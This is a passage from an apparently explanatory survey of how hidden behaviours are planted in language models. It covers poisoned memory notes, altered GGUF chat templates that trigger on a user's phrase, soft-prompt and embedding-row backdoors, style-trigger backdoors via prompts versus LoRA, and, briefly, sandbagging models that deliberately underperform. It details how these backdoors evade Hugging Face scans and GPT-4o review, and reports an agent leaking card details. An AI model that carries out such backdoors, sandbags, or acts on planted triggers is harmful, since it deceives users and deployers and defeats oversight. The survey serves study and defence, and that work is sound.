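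One defence is to warn the model not to save notes when a document asks it to. An optimised version of this warning cut Kimi's storage of conversational goals from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stored nothing in either case. Even when the warning works, it doesn't remove notes the model has already saved.

### Instructions inside the model file

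A downloadable model comes with a *chat template*, a small program that combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into one sequence in the model's input format, with markers showing who wrote what. It runs on every query. GGUF, a widely used format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Anyone who republishes a model can change the template without training the model or having access to the computers on which other people will run it.

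In the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, the altered template searches the user's latest message for a phrase. If it finds the phrase, it inserts a hidden instruction before the deployer's system prompt. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original template. In the custom assistants described earlier, the model had to judge whether the condition held, and sometimes judged wrongly. The template makes this check with ordinary code, so a message without the phrase cannot set off the backdoor. The attacker is counting on users to include the phrase innocently, and one of the phrases tested was a polite request to answer precisely.

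The researchers tried this on 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions with a clean and an altered template, each with and without the phrase. Average accuracy was 0.896 with the clean template and no phrase, and stayed close to that when only the template was altered or only the phrase was present. With both, it fell to 0.148, ranging widely between models, from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.676 for Qwen3 4B.

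A second instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of triggered answers when the instruction asked for a visible address, 81% when it asked for one hidden in the formatting and 67% when it asked for an encoded one. No model included the address without both the trigger phrase and the altered template. Results were similar in the four programs the researchers used to run the models.

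They also gave an altered model to a web-browsing agent and had it buy goods in a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. Many defences for agents look for malicious instructions in the web pages and messages they read. The defences tested here did little against the template, whose instruction arrives as part of the system prompt. The one that clearly lowered the attack's success rate also stopped the agent from doing its legitimate tasks.

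A different design, in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave less even results. It used the template to add a fixed rule to every system prompt, such as an order to give a certain label to any text containing a nonsense word, so the model had to apply the condition itself. On film reviews, the nonsense word produced the attacker's label 99.62% of the time in Llama 3.1 70B but only 47.00% in the much smaller Phi-3.5, where chance was 50%. The rule could also harm performance on text without the trigger, as when Mistral Small's accuracy at sorting text messages fell from 77.25% to 51.75%.

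Wang and colleagues report success rates above 91% for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They could not change these models' templates, so they put the rule in the system prompt. The experiment is therefore another test of hidden system prompts, not of templates.

An altered template stays in the file when a deployer restarts the software or passes the model on. It should also survive further training, which changes the weights but not the template. The same training could remove a backdoor in the weights. A system prompt that a supplier puts in the model's configuration, as Wei and colleagues describe, would persist in the same way as the template.

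Anyone who opens the template can easily find the instruction, but few people have a reason to look. Both groups uploaded altered files to Hugging Face and got no warning from its security scans, which look for malware and unsafe code. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each of 40 altered templates contained harmful instructions, repeating the question five times per template. It never flagged 35 of them. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since a rule for labelling film reviews doesn't look harmful. GPT-4o also judged each template as a whole, which had worked less well than checking sentence by sentence in the tests on GPT Store prompts.

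Comparing the template with the original developer's version is more reliable, because the extra lines stand out. Fogel and colleagues doubt this is practical at scale, since many organisations change their templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag all of these changes. But the task may be manageable. By their count, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 520 hours. Disguised instructions would take longer to find, and reviewers would have to keep up with new templates.

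So far the platforms have not taken responsibility for the problem. Fogel and colleagues reported it in June 2025 to Hugging Face, which decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### Who can read and remove the text

| Where the text is | Who can read it | Who can delete it | Does replacing the model remove it? |
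|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt on a server | The developer and the platform; users only if someone publishes or extracts it | The developer or the platform | No, the server sends the same text to the new model |
| An assistant's long-term memory | The operator; the user, if the product shows saved notes | The operator; the user, if the product allows it | No, if the new model uses the same notes |
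| Template or configuration of a downloaded model | Anyone who has the file and inspects that part | Each deployer, in their own copy | Yes, if the new model comes with a clean template; no, if only the weights change |

Upgrading the model, which might seem the most thorough remedy, fails in the first two cases.

How long an instruction lasts also depends on how many copies of it exist. Grok's instruction reached every user at once, but a single edit by xAI removed it for all of them. A false memory affects one user, and someone has to find it in that user's notes. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but copies already downloaded keep the altered template until each owner replaces it.

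## Learned soft prompts, and a learned vector placed in a model file

A reviewer can read a hidden instruction in a system prompt, a saved note or a chat template, but a soft prompt is a file of numbers with no text to read. It is also harder to deliver, because ordinary chat services accept text and not vectors. The people at risk are those who run a model themselves or use a service that loads trained prompts. Researchers have tried attacks through prompts licensed for a job such as sorting customer reviews, and through downloaded models in which someone has replaced one of the embeddings.

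### Backdoors in searched and trained prompts

*PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) tested the first route. In the paper's scenario, a specialist trains a prompt and licenses it to a company, which sees that it works on ordinary inputs and deploys it. The specialist also knows a trigger that makes the model answer wrongly. For the same models and tasks, Yao and colleagues made such prompts both as ordinary tokens found by a search program and as learned vectors.

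The tasks were fill-in-the-blank exercises. The model receives a film review, the prompt and a blank, and the word it puts in the blank counts as its classification of the review. For triggered inputs the attacker needs a second set of words, which the researchers chose from those the model already rated as likely in the blank, leaving out the correct ones. This makes the backdoor easier to fit into a short prompt, but the results don't show whether a prompt could force a word the model would hardly ever use there.

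Training nests one optimisation inside another, so the prompt and the trigger adapt to each other. The inner optimisation trains the prompt while the model and the trigger stay fixed. Of its examples, 95% are clean and 5% contain the trigger and the attacker's answer, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.05 in the objective given earlier. The outer optimisation searches for a better trigger. Because tokens are discrete, it uses the gradient of the backdoor loss to shortlist the tokens likely to help most, then tests them and keeps the one with the highest attack success rate (ASR).

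The models were LLaMA-7B and two older models built to fill in blanks, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. The table gives LLaMA-7B's results on three of the six datasets. The soft prompts in the table come from P-Tuning v2, which, like prefix tuning, adds learned vectors at every layer.

| LLaMA-7B | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | Whole film reviews (IMDb) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) |
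|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, accuracy | 85.28% | 80.68% | 46.54% |
| Hard prompt, ASR | 100% | 95.20% | 93.20% |
| Soft prompt, accuracy | 95.38% | 90.20% | 90.20% |
| Soft prompt, ASR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with every model, prompt type and dataset. Hard and soft prompts differ more in ordinary accuracy. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, and a company would have little reason to license a hard prompt that scores 46.54%. Yao and colleagues report that adding the backdoor reduced accuracy by less than 10% in every case, so the clean hard prompt must have scored below 57%, and the backdoor is not the main cause of the low score.

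This experiment doesn't compare tokens and vectors fairly, because the hard prompts had 4 tokens and the soft prompts had 10 to 32 vectors. Four tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 allow about $10^{18}$ different prompts, or 60 bits of information. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 655,000 bits at two bytes per number, and P-Tuning v2 multiplies that by the number of layers. A hard prompt of ten tokens would hold only 150 bits, so vectors would have far more capacity even at equal length. But this experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in accuracy a longer hard prompt would close.

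The ASRs may also be slightly too high. The outer search uses the test set to choose a trigger, so if the final results come from the same examples, they are for the trigger that did best on those examples. Every task also asks for a single word from a short list, so testing whether a learned vector can control a whole written answer would require a different experiment.

### One learned vector in the embedding table

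Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) carried out a soft prompt attack in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, and found a way to deliver the learned vector using only text. The attacker downloads an open model, trains a vector for it, and stores the vector in the model's embedding table as the entry for some token. Anyone who then types that token puts the attacker's vector into the model.

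The attacker then republishes the model. Many people download copies republished by other users, because some originals require users to apply for access and the copies are often compressed to run on cheaper hardware. In early 2024, Llama 2's official page had about 1.4 million downloads in a month, and one user's compressed version had about 248,000.

The attacker trains the vector like an ordinary soft prompt, starting from random values, but places it after the request instead of before it. Training needs no clean examples because the vector isn't used in requests that lack the trigger. The attacker can also choose the trigger after training. The researchers assigned one trained vector to the letter "é", then to the token "Sdk", then to a new token reading "Thx! :D", and got identical results because the model receives the same vector each time.

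In the first experiment, the model had to answer every triggered request with one fixed sentence, such as a false claim about who won the 2020 US presidential election. With ten training examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, produced that exact sentence in 999 of 1,000 tests. Across four models, three sentences and two sets of requests, the lowest count was 907.

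A fixed sentence in reply to an unrelated question is easy to notice. The second test was closer to a hidden behaviour that someone might actually use, since the model had to answer the question properly but in the style of a pirate. GPT-3.5 judged the style, and between 84% and 99% of triggered answers passed, depending on the model and the questions. With Vicuna-7B, a single training example was enough for 91%. The researchers also trained a vector to work the false election claim into otherwise normal answers about the election, which resembles recommending a brand within a good recipe. They print one successful answer and say that not all were as good, but they give no success rate.

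On inputs without the trigger, the altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, because without the token the software never looks up the changed entry and every calculation stays the same. The scores therefore don't measure how often people would type the token by accident. Many French words begin with "é", and some could set off the backdoor, depending on how the software splits them into tokens. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table to score possible output tokens, so a changed entry would slightly alter their probabilities at every step.

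A more common token would reach more people. If the attacker replaces the entry for "recipe", everyone who asks for a recipe sets off the behaviour. But the model no longer receives the word's original vector, so it may misinterpret the request. Topic triggers in hidden system prompts avoid this problem because the words keep their meaning. Neither *PoisonPrompt* nor *SOS!* tested a topic as the trigger.

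### Are the weights really unchanged?

The attack overwrites one row of the model's embedding table. Yang, Backes and colleagues describe it as leaving the model's weights unmodified, which is true of the attention matrices and the small networks in each layer. But the embedding table is also part of the model file and would ordinarily be counted among the weights. In Llama 2 7B, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million in all, or 2% of the model.

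A change to a single row is easy to find. If a defender subtracted the original model's weights, as for a merged LoRA, every row of the embedding table would be zero except that one. Unlike a LoRA's traces, the row's position identifies the trigger token, so the defender can type it and see what the model does. Copying the original row back removes the backdoor completely. If the attacker has added a new token, the table has an extra row and the tokenizer's vocabulary has an extra entry, which a defender can notice without comparing any weights.

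The researchers don't report trying this comparison. Compression changes nearly every number slightly, so the defender would have to look for one row that differs far more than rounding can explain, as a vector trained from a random start should. A legitimately fine-tuned copy might also have changes throughout the table, though one replaced row would probably still stand out. The more serious obstacle is that many people download an unofficial copy to avoid applying for the official one, so they have nothing to compare it with.

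Filtering the user's text is less reliable because the attacker picks the token. ONION, the filter for out-of-place words, removed 99% of the triggers when the token was "é", but only 3% when it was "Thanks." or "Thx."

### Many words for one vector

A backdoor triggered by a single word may miss users who have a different word for the same thing, such as a British user who writes "lorry" where an American would write "truck". In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) train one vector and then adjust the embeddings of several words to match it, so that any of them activates the same behaviour. Adding another word requires no new poisoned data and no retraining of the model. They report success rates near 100% in tests on four models and six languages.

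EmbedX also reports an average time of 0.53 seconds, presumably only for linking a word to a finished vector. The whole method takes much longer because it has a middle stage that SOS lacks. After training the vector with the model frozen, the attacker trains the model's weights on poisoned data, with extra loss terms that keep the model's internal activity on triggered inputs close to its activity on clean ones. EmbedX is therefore a hybrid of a soft prompt and fine-tuning. Restoring the original embedding table might not completely remove the backdoor, and comparing the model with the original would show changes well beyond the table.

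*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the method's main limitation is that it requires full access to the model. The shared vector might also help a defender detect the change. If "truck", "lorry" and their translations have nearly the same embedding, but were further apart in the original model, the embedding table contains a cluster of near-duplicates. In principle, a defender could search for such clusters without the original file, although some words in a clean model also have similar embeddings.

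### Why a soft prompt is hard to read

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues tried this and could make little sense of the resulting sequences. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result can also be misleading, because it can be a fluent sentence unrelated to what the prompt does.

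They added a second term to the usual training loss. The first term rewards good performance on a task, and the second penalises distance from the embeddings of a text chosen in advance:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p, p_d)$$

Here $p$ is the soft prompt, $p_d$ is the chosen text and $\gamma$ is the weight on keeping $p$ close to $p_d$. The chosen texts were 32 descriptions of other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and all five tasks were classification tasks.

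One of the resulting prompts sorts news stories by subject with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another grades film reviews and reads as a line of computer code. On the main film-review task, prompts that read as irrelevant text scored 91.9% on average, against 92.4% for unconstrained prompts, and their readings matched the chosen text almost word for word. The match was weakest on a task about question types, with 86% word overlap.

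Khashabi and colleagues also forced some prompts to read as a correct description of their task. These performed no better than prompts that read as nonsense, so a reassuring translation is no evidence that a prompt does what the translation describes.

Part of the explanation is that the nearest-token method gives the same reading to all of the infinitely many vectors around each token's vector in the table. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors with the same reading, because each layer can enlarge a small difference in its input. This fits with the finding that disguising the prompt reduced accuracy less in larger models. The relative loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. However, the researchers had trouble disguising prompts of only four vectors.

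They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers the prompt's nearest-token reading, which is an innocent description of the task, but the prompt discriminates against a minority. They didn't build such a prompt. Their experiments show that one can disguise a prompt for an ordinary task, and adding a trigger would be a further step. But the experiments are enough to rule out nearest-token readings as an audit. With SOS, such a reading wouldn't help either, since the user sees the token "é" whatever numbers are stored in its row.

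### What a soft prompt can and cannot do

In theory, a vector can control far more than a token can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, first consider a model that always picks the most probable next token. Given a one-token prompt from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the model can produce at most $V$ different outputs. They then construct a small transformer in which a single learned vector can produce any of the $V^N$ possible sequences of $N$ tokens. They store the wanted sequence in the vector's entries, one token per entry, and build the network to read them out.

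Real models aren't built for this, but soft prompts keep part of their advantage. When the researchers tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as the prompt, the model gave 24,426 different completions. By varying one vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and they hadn't searched exhaustively.

The limits appear when the model's weights are fixed and the prompt has to change how the model processes someone else's text. In an attention layer, each position gives every position it can see a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If a learned vector at the front has the score $z_0$ and the user's words have scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the weight on word $j$ is

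$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{r=1}^{n} e^{z_r}}$$

Dividing the weights of two words, $a_j / a_k = e^{z_j - z_k}$, makes $z_0$ disappear. The learned vector can take attention away from the user's words, but only from all of them in proportion. Suppose the weights on "lentil", "soup" and "recipe" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the vector takes half of the total. They become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and "lentil" still has twice the weight of "soup". If $t$ is the layer's original output and $\beta$ the vector's share of attention, the new output is

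$$t' = (1 - \beta)\,t + \beta\,v$$

where $v$ is the vector's own contribution. Because the vector comes before the user's text, $v$ is the same whatever the user writes. The layer's output moves in a fixed direction, and only the distance varies.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills that a model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention, whereas fine-tuning the same number of parameters can. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a trained model as approximately a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt then works as evidence about which task is at hand, and no evidence can raise the probability of a task if that probability starts at zero.

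*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the attention argument. It reports experiments in which prefixes changed a model's attention patterns considerably, and more so as the prefix grew longer, yet still performed badly, so it looks for another cause of the poor performance. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The proportions of attention between the user's words stay fixed within one layer if its inputs stay fixed, but a long prefix can take a large share of the total attention, and a change in one layer's output also changes the attention scores in the next. It is still unclear whether fixed proportions explain the failures on new tasks.

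These limits give little protection against hidden behaviours, because few such behaviours need a new skill. A model can already talk like a pirate, recommend a product or repeat a sentence, which is probably why SOS needed so few examples. The argument about a fixed direction also doesn't fully apply to SOS, because its vector comes after the request and the deeper layers can combine it with what the user wrote. Harder tasks need more vectors. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the paper that introduced the layer-by-layer version, found that performance stopped improving beyond about 10 vectors for turning tables into sentences and about 200 for summarising articles. Training vectors only at the input sharply reduced performance.

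Hard prompts are also limited by their number. There are about $10^{45}$ ten-token prompts and about $10^{90}$ twenty-token answers, so most of those answers have no ten-token prompt that would produce them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits of this kind. Finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A prompt much shorter than the answer has less and less influence as the answer goes on. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token.

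They present these as limits that soft prompts don't share, but the results aren't directly comparable. As Yu and colleagues note, the positive results for soft prompts come from quite different settings, some of which involve changes to the embedding layer or specially constructed models. A soft prompt of fixed length can also lose influence when the input is long, because it then receives a small share of attention, according to *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. That could weaken a hidden behaviour late in a long conversation, whether the prompt is made of text or vectors. An attacker who only wants the model to name a brand once in a recipe might never reach any of these limits, since that demands much less than dictating a whole answer.

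### Moving a prompt to another model

A soft prompt made for one model usually fails on an unrelated one, even when their embeddings are the same size. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the example of two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their internal numbers differently, as if one had rotated the other's coordinate system. Changing the text affects both networks in the same way, but adding a vector to their internal numbers does not, because the same list of numbers points in a different direction in each network.

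If the rotation is random and the vector has $H$ entries, the effect on the second network is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the effect on the first, and is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. For $H = 4{,}096$, this factor is 1.2%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also tested eight language models, divided into three groups so that the models in each group had embeddings of the same size. They trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with requests it would normally refuse, then tried the same vectors on the other models in its group. The prompts almost never worked on a second model. The training was unstable, and some prompts worked poorly even on the model they were trained on, which weakens the result. But the prompts that worked well on their own model also failed on the others.

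Soft prompts transferred better between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts made for one version often worked just as well on another. The internal vectors of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions), compared with below 0.05 for unrelated models.

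Results from SOS suggest that a vector doesn't always transfer between related models. A vector trained on Vicuna-7B reproduced its fixed sentence exactly in only 1 of 1,000 tests when moved to LLaMA, the model from which Vicuna was made. The answers were close, though, scoring 0.889 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, the score was 0.014. The pirate style hardly transferred to either model. A vector trained on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 together produced the fixed sentence in 995 of 1,000 tests on Vicuna but only 6 of 1,000 on Llama 2. Fine-tuning may have changed Vicuna more than it changed the models in Gupta and colleagues' test, which were fine-tuned for at most 800 steps.

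An attacker can therefore use a learned vector on only one model and perhaps its near descendants. Since people often fine-tune popular open models and republish them, one vector might still work in many files. Text prompts transfer better to other models, though not reliably. When Gupta and colleagues searched for text strings on pairs of models that handle both images and text, success on 14 other such models ranged from 0 to 100%.

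### Defending without the original or the trigger

If the soft prompt is a separate file, a company can run the model with and without it on the same inputs and compare the answers. This would probably expose a brand recommendation in recipes, if the test inputs include requests for recipes. Testers are much less likely to include a rare trigger token by chance.

BEEAR, a defence described in the 2026 survey on fine-tuning security, doesn't require the defender to guess the token. Like *PoisonPrompt*, it nests one optimisation inside another, but for the opposite purpose. The inner optimisation looks for a change to the model's embeddings that brings out harmful behaviour on many inputs, as an unknown trigger would. The outer optimisation fine-tunes the model to answer safely even when that change is present, and includes ordinary examples to preserve its general performance.

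The defender still has to define what counts as harmful, since the inner search needs a target. This is fairly easy for a model that gives dangerous instructions. But a recommendation of olive oil is harmless in itself, so a defender who doesn't already suspect it would have no reason to search for it.

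## One behaviour implanted by prompt and by fine-tuning

The attack success rates given so far come from different models, tasks and hidden behaviours, so they can't show whether a written prompt works better than training. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) introduced standard tests for backdoors to address the same problem, since researchers had mostly studied each attack in isolation. Wei and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in their April 2026 study of style triggers by implanting the same hidden behaviour through both prompts and training.

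### A backdoor for an unknown customer

Their attacker supplies a model that a company uses to draft replies to customer-support tickets. The attacker later sends the company a harmless-looking ticket written in a particular style, and the model adds to its reply a fixed sentence directing the reader to a website. The link could reach other customers if staff forward the reply or save it as a template. Unlike in the olive-oil assistant example, the attacker supplies the trigger.

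The researchers tried six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. A language model rewrote ordinary text in each style while keeping its meaning. For comparison, they used a nonsense word, a fixed sentence, and text that GPT-3.5 had reworded without a named target style.

A supplier doesn't know who will download the model or what they will use it for. Wei and colleagues therefore built both versions from Alpaca, a public collection of general requests and answers, and tested them on 200 support tickets from a different dataset. The prompt version contained a hidden rule and six worked examples, three with the trigger and three without. For the LoRA version, they trained the model on Alpaca examples, a fifth of which were poisoned.

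### Phi-4 with a hidden prompt and with LoRA

Only one model, Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), went through both versions of the ticket test.

| Trigger | Prompt, ASR | Prompt, false activations | LoRA, ASR | LoRA, false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 31.5% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.5% |
| Poetic style | 30.5% | 3.0% | 99.0% | 17.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 23.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.5% |
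| Informal style | 29.5% | 6.0% | 81.5% | 9.5% |
| Legal style | 35.5% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 13.0% |
| Step-by-step style | 41.0% | 0.5% | 86.5% | 10.5% |
| Nonsense word | 36.5% | 2.5% | 86.5% | 2.0% |

The LoRA version inserted the sentence between two and four times as often as the prompt. With the biblical style, it did so in 194 of 200 triggered tickets, against 63 for the prompt, a gap far too large to be chance. The difference in false activations for that style, three tickets against none, is too small to mean much. But with the poetic style, the LoRA version put the link into 34 of 200 ordinary replies, against 6 for the prompt, which is often enough that a company would soon notice.

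The hidden prompt lowered the quality of the replies more than LoRA did. The researchers scored the replies with METEOR, which measures similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1. Phi-4 scored 0.314 without a backdoor. With the hidden prompt, it scored between 0.274 and 0.284 for the six styles, and with LoRA between 0.289 and 0.324. The hidden prompt probably distracts the model from the ticket because it contains a long rule with six examples about other subjects, which the LoRA version doesn't need in its prompt.

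### Why the gap depends on the model

The same hidden prompt worked much better on GPT-4 Turbo, with an ASR of 90.0% for the biblical style and 91.5% for the poetic style, and no false activations for either. These results are close to LoRA's on Phi-4, and for the poetic style the prompted backdoor is more selective than the LoRA one.

With a hidden prompt, the model has to recognise the style and apply the rule itself, whereas training changes the weights so that the style alone makes the inserted sentence more likely. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how well each one understands text.

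Phi-4 doesn't seem to have failed because it couldn't recognise the style, though. It did hardly better with the nonsense word, which it could spot without any sense of style. The researchers also used hidden prompts to make seven models, including Phi-4, put news stories in the wrong category. The Shakespearean trigger had an average ASR of 98.95% on that task, so no model can have scored below 92%. Phi-4 could evidently detect Shakespearean English when it only had to answer with a category, but it inserted the sentence in just 23.0% of Shakespearean tickets. The change from Alpaca examples to tickets may also have contributed, but settling this would take results for the prompt version on Alpaca, which the study doesn't have.

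*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) may explain why a model can register a rule without following it. In 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, information about the system prompt was present at every layer, but the prompt substantially changed the computation at only some of them. Instructions about persona or format had deep effects, while safety instructions had very little effect. The deeper the effect, the more the model's behaviour tended to change (a correlation of 0.761). A rule to add a sentence under a stylistic condition might have an effect of any depth, and the depth could differ between models.

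Differences in capability don't fully explain the results. GPT-3.5 inserted the sentence in 89.5% of biblical tickets but only 3.0% of Shakespearean ones, although it had handled Shakespearean news stories. It also did better than GPT-4 Turbo with the informal style (73.0% against 59.5%). Three models are too few to establish a trend.

### When ordinary training fails

The LoRA results above depend on a change to the training loss. With the ordinary loss, LoRA often failed even on new Alpaca requests, which resemble the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the step-by-step trigger worked 1.5% of the time, the legal style 2.0% and the Shakespearean style 11.0%. In Mistral 7B, the same triggers worked 86.5%, 58.0% and 81.5% of the time.

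Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to the length of the answers. The ordinary loss adds up one term per token. If a normal answer has 200 tokens and the attacker's inserted sentence has 12, the sentence accounts for about 6% of the terms, and the rest train the model to answer well. They therefore gave the inserted sentence extra weight in poisoned examples and penalised it in clean ones. In Llama, this raised the ASR to 94.0% for the step-by-step style, 63.0% for the legal style and 94.0% for the Shakespearean style.

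Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the nonsense word reached 98.5% in Llama with the ordinary loss and the same inserted sentence. The model probably needs a stronger signal, or more examples, to connect a style with that sentence, because a style is spread over a whole passage, while a single unusual token is an easy cue to learn.

Someone who only contributes poisoned data can't change the loss in this way, and has to rely on the victim's ordinary training to implant the behaviour. LoRA can even serve as a defence in that case. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes work at NTU Singapore on using LoRA-based fine-tuning to reduce the effect of poisoned data.

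The modified loss also made some backdoors less selective, particularly on the unfamiliar tickets. In Llama, it raised false activations for the legal style from 1.0% to 13.0% on Alpaca, and the rate reached 73.5% on the tickets. Perhaps the formal language of many support tickets resembled the legal style closely enough to activate a backdoor trained on general requests. The most extreme result came when the trigger was text reworded by GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-14B inserted the sentence in 98.5% of triggered tickets and 97.5% of ordinary ones, so the trigger made almost no difference. A backdoor built without knowledge of its eventual use can keep working in a new setting but also activate without the trigger that was supposed to keep it hidden.

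Results also varied between training runs. In the main Alpaca test, Llama's ASR was 96.0% for the biblical style and 90.5% for the informal one. When the researchers later trained each model ten times per trigger, Llama's averages fell to 68.35% and 49.30%. Phi-4 was more consistent, averaging 94.45% for the biblical style and 95.20% for the poetic one, both within about two points of its earlier scores. The table's large gap between prompt and LoRA is therefore unlikely to come from one unusually successful training run.

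### Differences other than the method

Phi-4 is the only model that allows a direct comparison, but even there the comparison is uneven, because LoRA's training loss was improved and no similar effort went into improving the hidden prompt. LoRA was not tested with the ordinary loss on the tickets. On Alpaca, the ordinary loss gave Phi-4 an ASR of 69.0% for the biblical style and 87.5% for the poetic style. Both are well above the prompt's scores on tickets, so the better loss probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

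The proprietary models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are several generations old, and the researchers attacked them only through prompts. Newer models followed hidden rules well in the coding tests by Chen and colleagues, so a prompt's disadvantage may be smaller today, at least in the strongest models. Wei and colleagues report that their style triggers mostly escaped two filters for suspicious text, and a variant of the attack often escaped a scanner for backdoored models.

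### All three methods in one experiment

The style-trigger study did not test soft prompts. *Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared all three methods, but with a simpler behaviour and older models. It used GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-7B, adapted to classification tasks such as sorting encyclopaedia entries by subject. The hidden behaviour was to choose one fixed category whenever the text began with a certain Japanese word.

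They implanted it with mislabelled examples in a written prompt, with a soft prompt of ten vectors and with LoRA. To make the comparison fairer, they adjusted the amount of training data so that all three methods had similar ordinary accuracy. For the encyclopaedia entries, this took 4 examples in the written prompt, 300 for LoRA and 800 for the soft prompt. They then varied the share of poisoned examples up to 75% for each method, or three of the four examples in the written prompt.

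The written prompt's ASR stayed close to the level of random guessing in all three models, however many of its examples were poisoned. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model given so few examples relies on what it learned in earlier training. Soft prompts and LoRA had much higher ASRs, which rose with the share of poisoned data, while ordinary accuracy fell slightly. The paper presents these results only as charts, so the gap between soft prompts and LoRA is hard to judge.

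Their written prompt was a weak version of the method because it never stated the rule. Zhang and colleagues had a similar result when they removed the rule from their prompts and left only mislabelled examples. The comparison with soft prompts and LoRA therefore shows that both can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples alone, where a short written prompt could not, but it doesn't show how either would compare with an explicit instruction. No study seems to have tested an explicit instruction, a soft prompt and fine-tuning on the same model with the same behaviour.

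A better-designed set of examples can work even without a rule. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) gave models about a dozen film reviews with correct labels. Some of the negative reviews ended with the same irrelevant sentence. When a new review also ended with that sentence, the models usually called it negative. The researchers compared their results with those of a fine-tuned backdoor from another paper and those of a written rule like the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

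| ASR on film reviews | Fine-tuned backdoor | Poisoned examples in the prompt | Written rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 48.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 98.4% | 92.8% |

In the two larger models, the poisoned examples did almost as well as fine-tuning. In the smallest model, they did much better than fine-tuning, but accuracy on ordinary reviews was only 72.9%, compared with 89.0% for the fine-tuned version. Small differences in this table mean little because the fine-tuning figures come from a separate experiment.

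The choice of trigger probably explains much of the disagreement with Wen and colleagues. In OPT-6.7B, another open model, Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.78% with the trigger sentence at the end of each review and 36.19% with it at the beginning. With a single nonsense word at the end instead, the ASR was 85.04% in that model and 23.10% in the larger OPT-30B. Wen and colleagues used a single word at the beginning and at most three poisoned examples, so their near-random results may reflect those choices more than a general weakness of written prompts.

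### One test for a prompted and a trained behaviour

A prompt and fine-tuning can also produce similar behaviour that responds in the same way when the model is damaged. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. In one version, a prompt told Mistral 7B to answer questions wrongly. In another, fine-tuning taught it to imitate a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. The multiple-choice questions covered hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

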